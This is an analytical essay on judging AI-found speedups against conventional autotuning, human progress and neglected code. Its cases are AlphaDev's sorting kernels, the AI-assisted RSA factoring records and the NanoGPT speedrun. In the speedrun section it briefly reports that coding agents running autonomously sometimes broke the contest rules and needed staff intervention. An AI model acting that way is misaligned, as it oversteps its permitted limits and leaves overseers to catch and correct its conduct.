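*Autotuning*, a conventional automatic search over a program's settings or variants, has a long record in numerical software. When a user installs ATLAS, a linear algebra library from the 1990s, it generates many versions of its matrix multiplication, with different block sizes and loop arrangements, times them on the user's machine and keeps the fastest. FFTW, which computes Fourier transforms, chooses a plan by timing different ways to split a transform into smaller ones, such as 1,000 points into 10 groups of 100 or 8 groups of 125.

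AutoTVM and Ansor are newer tools for AI operations, which have too many variants to time all of them. With AutoTVM, an engineer writes a template with blanks for settings such as block sizes, and a statistical model uses the first timings to predict which other variants are worth trying. Ansor needs no template because it builds program outlines from general rules. It then fills in the details at random and evolves the fastest programs.

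Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026), in *KernelFoundry*, credit ATLAS and FFTW with showing that systematic search can match hand-tuned code. They add that tools with learned predictions need a lot of training data and often do badly on new hardware. But all four tools choose among variants that people have defined through a template or a set of rules. FlashAttention, for example, differs from the ordinary method for attention by keeping running totals, so that it never has to store the full table of comparisons between words. Somebody has to think of that change first, because no choice of block size will produce it.

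Language models can propose such changes, and they work well alongside conventional search. In KernelFoundry, a code-evolution system from Intel, the model can write a template and list the valid settings, and an ordinary tuner then times the combinations. To judge a gain reported for such a system, the assessor should check how much of it remains when the same tuner runs on an engineer's template.

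A fair test would spend the same amount of money on the AI and on a conventional autotuner. Suppose a kernel has three block sizes with five options each and three other settings with four options each, which makes 5³ × 4³ = 8,000 variants. If each takes five seconds to compile and time, one GPU at $3 an hour can try them all in 11 hours for $33. For $14, roughly what each of Gemini 4 Neon's programs cost in Omokage, the tuner could try about 3,400. If the best of those is within a percent or two of the AI's kernel, conventional search could have given the company nearly all of the gain years ago.

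### Sorting routines from a laptop

AlphaDev's sorting routines are a good test case because two computer scientists at Saarland University later tried to find them by conventional means. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) built programs one instruction at a time and ran each unfinished program on every possible ordering of the items (six orderings for three items). As a program sorts them, some orderings become identical, and the program is finished when only the sorted one is left.

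About 10^40 programs are possible for four items and 20 instructions. The search avoids most of them by merging programs that have the same effect and dropping any program that has lost one of the items. It also drops programs that have made much less progress than the best one so far. With these rules, it examined only about 70,000 states for four items.

| Items | Ullrich and Hack's search | AlphaDev's learning system | AlphaDev's random search |
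|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| 5 | 11 minutes | about 17.5 hours | about 5.75 hours |

Ullrich and Hack describe their search as two orders of magnitude faster than AlphaDev. That is true of AlphaDev's learning system, the only other method in their comparison that found programs for sorting more than three items from scratch. But the last column shows a variant from AlphaDev's own paper that starts from a working program and makes random changes, and it was four times as fast as the new search on four items. AlphaDev's code isn't public, so its times come from its paper and are for a cluster of Google's AI chips, while the new search ran on a laptop. However, the table leaves out the time the two researchers spent devising rules that work only for sorting.

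The search also found faster routines, because it could list all 5,602 of the shortest programs for three items and time each one. For four items there were over two million, so the researchers timed a sample of 4,000.

| Test | Best routine from the search | AlphaDev's routine | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 items, alone | 5.8 ms | 6.7 ms | 1.16 |
| 3 items, inside quicksort | 759 ms | 787 ms | 1.04 |
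| 3 items, inside mergesort | 1,223 ms | 1,297 ms | 1.06 |
| 4 items, alone | 9.4 ms | 10.4 ms | 1.11 |
| 4 items, inside quicksort | 800 ms | 822 ms | 1.03 |
| 5 items, alone | 14.8 ms | 16.2 ms | 1.09 |

Some of this advantage is probably luck, since the winner in each row is the fastest of thousands of candidates. More tellingly, a simple hand-written routine, which copies the items into local variables and swaps them where necessary, came within 2% of AlphaDev's time in all five tests with three or four items. A recent compiler optimized this routine, and the compiler available when AlphaDev's routines entered LLVM in 2022 may not have done as well.

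For four items, Ullrich and Hack proved that there was nothing to find. A two-week exhaustive search showed that no program of 19 copies, comparisons and conditional copies can sort four items. The textbook method takes 20, in five compare-and-swap steps of four instructions each. (These counts leave out loading and storing the items, which is why AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine for three items counts as 11 here.)

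Changing the set of allowed instructions helped more than searching within it. When the researchers let the search use instructions that directly return the smaller or larger of two numbers, its routines ran 1.27 to 1.39 times as fast as the best earlier ones. Even the textbook method, rewritten with these instructions, beat the best earlier routines. The search could not have made that change itself, which is the same limit that autotuning has.

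Conventional tools could have found AlphaDev's shortcut for three items. Ullrich and Hack used Chuffed, an existing constraint solver, to find a shortest routine in about four minutes from a plain statement of the problem, and in under a second with two extra rules about comparisons. But they were responding to AlphaDev and already knew from its results that a shorter routine existed. Without AlphaDev, the shortcut might have stayed undiscovered for years because nobody was looking for it. Conventional search also has trouble with larger problems. None of the existing solvers found a routine for four items, even with a week on a larger machine, and they found that checking every ordering became impractical at around six items.

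### Two days instead of months

Some announcements describe the gain as labor saved. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found better rules for Google's caches in two days, whereas earlier work had needed "a concerted, human-intensive effort spanning months". They don't say how many hours people worked on either effort or how large the improvement was.

The two days probably cover only the time the search ran. Someone also had to write the evaluator, collect records of real cache use and review the result. Some of that material may have come from the earlier months of work, which would have given the search an advantage the engineers didn't have.

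Suppose three engineers at $4,000 a week each would have needed 13 weeks, for a total of $156,000. With the AI, two engineers spend three weeks on the evaluator and the review, which costs $24,000, and the search runs for two days. The announcement could accurately describe the change as two days instead of three months, a factor of about 45, but the labor cost fell by a factor of only 6.5.

The company saved even that labor only if it would have assigned the three engineers anyway. In that case, it also got the better rules about ten weeks sooner. Otherwise, it gets the full benefit of the new rules for as long as nobody would have worked on them.

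### The September 2026 factoring records

RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product is the public key. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. By 2020, the largest one that anyone had publicly factored was RSA-250, which has 250 decimal digits, or 829 bits. That record stood for more than six years and was then broken twice in 16 days.

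| | RSA-250 | RSA-260 | RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2020 | September 3, 2026 | September 19, 2026 |
| Size | 829 bits | 862 bits | 896 bits |
| Computing | 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors | 13.4 GPU-years | About 30 GPU-years |
| Duration | A few months | About two weeks | Ten days |

The figures for 2020 come from *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog. Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260 with the help of the company's Devin coding agents, as detailed in kjfriedo's Slovak report, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two factors of the larger number, so anyone can multiply them to check the result. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs.

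RSA-250 and RSA-260 were both factored with an existing algorithm, the number field sieve, using the open-source program CADO-NFS. The sieve first chooses a polynomial, then collects billions of useful number pairs, called relations, and finally combines them by solving a huge system of equations. Collecting relations, the step known as *sieving*, took 3,813 of the 4,900 GPU-days for RSA-260. The Devin agents helped write and optimize the GPU code, tune the settings and organize the runs.

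Lu estimates that sieving became about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known methods. A rough calculation supports this. By the standard formula for the sieve's running time, RSA-260 takes about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-250, so sieving it the old way would take about 6,400 core-years. Lu puts the cost of the whole computation at $414,000, including about $320,000 for sieving. Ten times the sieving cost would pay for 6,400 core-years at about 6 cents per core-hour, a plausible cloud price. The tenfold saving therefore compares GPUs with ordinary processors and reflects the hardware's advantage as well as the agents' work.

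The practical effect depends on the length of the key. By the same formula, a tenfold saving makes it possible to factor a number about 80 bits longer on the same budget. A 1024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. At Lu's prices, that would cost around $28 million if the last stage scaled as well as the others, which a government or a large company could afford. The 2048-bit keys in common use are safe from this kind of progress because they are about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896, according to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks attacks on RSA.

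### How neglect makes gains easy

Engineers usually try the most promising changes first, so the first improvements to neglected code are often the largest. Code that was once well tuned also counts as neglected if nobody has worked on it since the hardware changed. An AI system can then produce a large speedup by doing work that nobody had done.

The sieve had been neglected, though not completely. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units*, written when the record was 768 bits, moved one step of the sieve to a graphics card and left the "memory-intensive sieving" on ordinary processors. This division made sense because graphics cards then had very little memory. It made less sense as the cards improved, but few people had a reason to revisit it. The contest's cash prizes had ended long before, according to Scientific American, and a record attempt needed a great deal of hardware. *RSA-896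 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis had idle GPUs to use for RSA-896.

Someone would probably have moved the sieving to GPUs within a few years anyway. Two mathematicians had already factored a much smaller challenge number, RSA-155, in July 2026. They used a different kind of sieve, described in Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, that runs entirely on GPUs. If they also had help from AI, though, their work is weaker evidence of what people would have done without it.

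To find out whether a program was neglected, an assessor can ask these questions:

1. When did an expert last try to make it faster, and for how long? The dates of changes to the code are a good start, but failed attempts often leave no trace there, so it helps to ask the maintainers.
2. What hardware did that expert have?
3. Did anyone stand to gain from a faster version? A program that costs $5,000 a year to run rarely gets an engineer's attention.
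4. Had anyone tuned the baseline? An untuned one suggests that nobody had tried very hard.
5. What can a specialist do in a week without AI? At $4,000, this trial is cheap compared with most of the savings that companies announce. The specialist shouldn't see the AI's program first.

Claims that a group was already close to the answer, like the one Virginia Vassilevska Williams made about 3SUM, are useful but hard to test once the answer is public.

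Improving a neglected program is weaker evidence of the AI's ability, but the neglect can make the gain more valuable. Suppose a faster program would save $3,000 a year for two years before becoming obsolete, and an engineer would need two weeks, at a cost of $8,000, to write it. The company wouldn't approve the work, because it would cost $2,000 more than it saved. If an AI system can do it for $200, including review, the company gains savings it would otherwise have missed. The same AI may fail on a program that experts have tuned for years, as six leading coding agents did with the production kernels of a large fleet.

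### Valuing the time gained

Let *V* be the yearly value of the gain, *L* the number of years before the program becomes obsolete, and *t* the number of years until someone would have found the same gain without the AI. The discovery is then worth

*V* × (the smaller of *t* and *L*),

before the cost of finding it. If conventional search would have found part of the gain immediately, *V* should include only the rest.

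Usually *t* is uncertain. If there is a constant chance *p* each year that someone finds the gain, the average time gained is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*) / (−ln(1 − *p*)).

The table uses the break-even calculation's imaginary large company, which saves $4 million a year with a faster kernel, but assumes that the kernel lasts three years.

| Without the AI | Time gained | Value of the AI's discovery |
|---|---|---|
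| Engineers find the same kernel in a month | 1 month | $0.33 million |
| An autotuner finds three-quarters of the gain immediately, and nobody finds the rest | 3 years, for a quarter of the gain | $3 million |
| Engineers find the same kernel in a year | 1 year | $4 million |
| Someone has a 50% chance of finding it each year | 1.26 years on average | $5 million |
| Someone has a 20% chance of finding it each year | 2.2 years on average | $8.7 million |
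| Nobody finds it | 3 years | $12 million |

The same kernel is worth 36 times as much in the last row as in the first. In the first row, the company also avoids paying its engineers to find the kernel. If their work would have cost $100,000, the discovery is worth $433,000, minus what the company spent on the AI search.

An assessor who can't narrow down *t* should report a range. For a kernel that a team was already working on, the first row may be close to the truth. For one that nobody has touched in six years, a 20% chance per year is a reasonable starting point, and a specialist who works on the kernel for a week can show whether that is far too low.

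## Comparing AI-found gains with human-driven progress

How soon someone else would have found a gain depends partly on how fast the field is improving. If the cost of a task halves every few months anyway, a 1% saving puts a company only a few days ahead, but in a field where nothing has improved for a decade, the same saving may be the best result in years.

### Rates for ordinary algorithms

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of *algorithm families*, groups of algorithms that solve the same problem. For example, the sorting family has 25 members, according to *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in new ways. For problems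 of moderate size, 30% to 43% of the families gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

These figures come from operation counts at a fixed input size and ignore constants. By that method, the 3SUM algorithm with an exponent of 1.962 counts as a 1.7-fold improvement for an input of a million numbers, whatever its constants turn out to be. The study covers only exact algorithms, so it gives no rate of improvement for heuristics such as Google's scheduling rule.

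Studies of solvers measure running time. A solver is a program that finds the best plan, such as an airline timetable, under a set of constraints. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared old solvers with current ones. Over about 20 years, better algorithms made solvers roughly 9 times as fast on linear problems and 50 times as fast on problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. Faster hardware added another factor of about 20 in both cases. The averages understate the progress, because current solvers take seconds to solve many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time.

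### Rates for language models

For language models, researchers usually ask how much computation it takes to train a model to a given loss. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its training data and its date. If newer models do better than older ones of the same size with the same data, the formula treats the difference as algorithmic progress. It expresses this progress as growth in "effective" parameters and "effective" data. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the two growth rates add up:

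1/*T*_C = 1/*T*_N + 1/*T*_D,

where *T*_C, *T*_N and *T*_D are the doubling times of effective computation, parameters and data. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, effective computation would double every 8.

The preferred formula gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, so the computation needed to reach a given loss halves in that time. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold improvement per year. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best formulas, the median was 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months. About eight months is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but a very uncertain one.

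An average rate also suggests steady progress, but the progress may have been uneven. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained three types of model at several scales: an LSTM (the standard design before 2017), a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer without the improvements made since 2017. The advantage of transformers over the LSTM grew with computation. At 2023 levels of computation, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. (If the total gain were 1,000-fold, the switch would contribute a factor of about 145 and everything else a factor of about 7.) Most of the remainder came from a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data.

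At small scale, the total gain between 2012 and 2023 could be as little as 20-fold, or a halving every two and a half years. The human-driven rate to compare with a small refinement to a small model would then be much slower than a halving every eight months.

### The falling price of a benchmark score

Users of language models care more about price. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a lot between tests. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold for another, and a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold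 for different levels of performance.

Price, computation and running time can move separately.

| Change | Computation | Running time | Price to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kernel does the same operations faster | Same | Lower | Lower if the company passes on the saving |
| A training method needs half the data | Lower | Lower | Lower if the company passes on the saving |
| The company buys faster chips | Same | Lower | Depends on what the chips cost |
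| A competitor forces a price cut | Same | Same | Lower |

A faster kernel doesn't count as progress in the figures from Ho and colleagues, because the number of operations stays the same. The 13-fold estimate is too broad to isolate algorithmic progress, because it also includes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

### Converting a saving into days

Suppose ordinary progress improves a task by a factor of *R* per year. A speedup of *s* is then worth

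365 × ln *s* / ln *R* days of ordinary progress.

A 1% saving is a speedup of 1/0.99. With a halving every eight months, *R* is 2^(12/8), or about 2.83, and the saving equals 365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln(2.83), or about 3.5 days of progress. With a 13-fold fall each year, it equals about 1.4 days.

| Measure of ordinary progress | Rate | A 1% saving is worth | A 20% saving is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers, linear problems | 9-fold in 20 years | 33 days | 2 years |
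| Solvers, problems with whole numbers | 50-fold in 20 years | 19 days | 14 months |
| Small language models, low estimate | 20-fold in 11 years | 13 days | 10 months |
| Language model training, computation | Halving every 8 months | 3.5 days | 78 days |
| Price of a benchmark score | 13-fold a year | 1.4 days | 32 days |

A 1% saving equals 2 to 6 days of human-driven progress, based on the 95% interval that Ho and colleagues give for the rate of progress.

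AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time therefore amounts to a few days of progress in training methods, though the comparison is loose because the cut is measured in running time and the progress in computation. OpenAI's 20% cut in the cost of running GPT-5.6 equals about a month of the usual fall in prices. This comparison is closer because both figures measure the cost of running a model.

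A gain equal to 3.5 days of progress can be worth millions of dollars. A company that adopts it pays 1% less from then on, and later improvements usually add to that saving instead of replacing it. The number of days is useful for judging whether AI has changed the pace of a field. With a halving time of eight months, AI would have to find about ten separate 1% savings a year, on top of what people were already finding, to raise the rate of progress by a tenth.

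### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest with fixed rules and hardware avoids some of these problems, because every entry improves the same quantity. The best-known one for language models is the NanoGPT speedrun, which *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) describes as a search for the fastest way to train a small model on eight H100 GPUs. An entry wins by reaching a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text in less time than the previous record. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is about 3.8%. Loss varies from run to run, so entrants must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that their average loss meets the target.

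The starting point was a 45-minute program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and others.

| Date | Time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting program |
| October 4, 2024 | 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimizer |
| November 19, 2024 | 5.03 minutes | A more flexible attention routine and much longer inputs |
| January 26, 2025 | 2.93 minutes | Smaller batches |
| March 2026 | 86.1 seconds | A simpler connection between layers |
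| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | A package of at least six changes |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints from a table of word sequences |

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports the times from 2026 and the 6.7 seconds. An assessor should check the contest's official history before calling that figure the record.

Most of the early gains came from training on less text. By early 2025, running time had fallen 15-fold, from 45 minutes to 3, and the training text had fallen almost 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* found a similar pattern across successive records, using AI models to estimate the computation behind each one. The estimates fell roughly in line with running time, so computation is a decent proxy for time, at least in this contest.

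The pace has been very uneven. The record halved about every two months until January 2025, then took about 13 months to halve again. From March to October 2026 it fell 13-fold, with the last two entries in the table accounting for a factor of 10 of that. A 1% saving equalled just under a day of progress in the first period and nearly six days in the second, so a speedup expressed in days of progress depends heavily on the period used for comparison.

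The 6.7-second entry also uses a different kind of method. While the GPUs train the model, CPUs that had been mostly idle go through 37 billion tokens of training text and build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that appear only one to five times in that text, a model without hints gives the correct token a probability of about 1% to 3%, while Brunborg's gives it 83% to 97%. But most of the gain comes from more ordinary phrases, many of which a much larger model has probably already learned, so the speedup may be far less than sixfold for the models that companies sell.

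Jordan tested this kind of transfer once. The October 2024 version of the program trained the small model about 3.5 times as fast as the original version did. On a model 12 times as large, with 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2's score on a standard test for $233 instead of $576, reducing the cost by a factor of 2.5. Jordan agrees that some of the contest's techniques are unlikely to work at large scale. Muon has done better than most, although its advantage over a well-tuned AdamW also shrinks as models grow.

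The contest's official time doesn't cover the whole process. In the early 2025 version, compiling the program took around five minutes before the timed run began, so someone who wanted to train the model once would hardly notice the difference between 40 seconds and 7 seconds.

### Records by people and by AI systems

The official history credits most records to people, but it credits four from between late 2025 and early 2026 to an AI system together with a person.

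| AI system | Change | Time before and after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Better division of work among GPUs, and changes to connections between layers | 159.4 s → 157.5 s | 1.2% |
| Locus | One kernel in place of several when calculating the loss | 106.9 s → 105.9 s | 0.9% |
| Aster | Better memory access in kernels | 92.1 s → 91.68 s | 0.5% |
| Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and short texts first | 90.96 s → 89.76 s | 1.3% |

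Together these four cut the time by 3.8%. All 41 records from Hiverge's to Station's cut it by 44%, so the AI systems set about 10% of the records and made 7% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Their average gain was 1.0%, against 1.4% for the other 37. With only four records, that difference could easily be chance. Station also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

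In June, Wang (2026) credited "AI-for-AI" work by the company Recursive with cutting the record by 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Brunborg's list has no entry at 77.34 and goes from 79.68 to 79.2 and then to 76.26, so Recursive's program may have been retimed or left out. The list doesn't include contributors' names, so it doesn't show how much AI helped with the drop to 39.9 seconds.

Agents have worked with much less supervision on a separate track of the contest, where entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the program that reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps wins. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, let two coding agents work on this track for about two weeks. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, in 2,950.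 The best human entry stood at 2,990.

The agents beat the human record by 2% after about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost $42,000, though Prime Intellect used machines that would otherwise have been idle. The staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the rules or stuck to one method for too long. Fewer steps may not mean less time, since this track ignores how long each step takes.

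The agents also relied on human work. They could read other entrants' public submissions, and Claude got one of its most important techniques from them after a restart. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The company concluded that its agents were very good at tuning and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

That was in May 2026, and models have improved since. A later comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covers 153 runs by 18 models. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, cut the step count to 2,726 in 8.7 days of agent time and closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting program and the human record. The published percentages imply a start of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. Fable 5 was well ahead of the human record from May, but the people working on the track, who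 may well have used AI themselves, had lowered that record by 13% since then.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

If AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal, the companies that use it most should see their progress accelerate. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and investment in the project. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

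In a November 29 interview, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different. He said a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) links this to a faster launch schedule.

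Both statements may be true. AI can do a large share of the work while progress continues at its old rate, for instance if each improvement is harder to find than the last and the lab would have slowed down without the help. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. Amdahl's law applies to research as well. If writing code took 30% of a project's time, reducing that to zero would make the project at most 1.43 times as fast.

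I'd give the October statement more weight as evidence about pace, because it rests on a measured trend, while the interview offers no figure.

### Why a single percentage misleads

Most progress in the speedrun has come from changes that look trivial individually but have a large combined effect. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025, with estimated savings of half a second to four seconds each. From early 2025 to March 2026, 56 records cut the time by an average of 1.3% each. Because speedups multiply, the total reduction was 52%, from 180.8 to 86.1 seconds, rather than the 73% you would get by adding the percentages.

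Savings from different changes multiply only if they are independent. Two changes that remove the same waste may save 5% each when tested alone but 6% together. Some changes even interfere with each other. When Prime Intellect had Claude remove parts of its winning program and retune the rest, the result improved by about 20 steps because some of the parts had been making it worse.

Later changes can also undo earlier ones. In November 2024 a record cut the time from 12.0 to 10.8 minutes by *untying* the table that turns tokens into numbers from the layer that turns numbers back into tokens, so that they no longer shared parameters. A later record tied them again and saved 2.5%. Soon afterwards another kept them tied for the first two-thirds of training and then separated them. Each step improved on the program of its day, but the 10% gain from 2024 can no longer be found in the code as a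 separate contribution.

The hardest problem is finding human progress to compare with. A record under a person's name may include a lot of AI-written code, and the agents' records build on people's ideas. One workaround is to start agents from an old record. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asks agents to reproduce 19 human records, each time starting from the program behind the previous record, with or without hints. But those records are public, and newer models may have learned the answers in training. It is also getting harder to recruit engineers who will work for months without AI to provide a baseline.

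Which rate of progress to compare against depends on the purpose of the comparison. Rates from before about 2024 are best for judging what AI has added, because Ho and colleagues measured a period when people did nearly all the work. The current rate is the right one for estimating how far ahead a new program puts its owner, whether people or AI are driving that rate.
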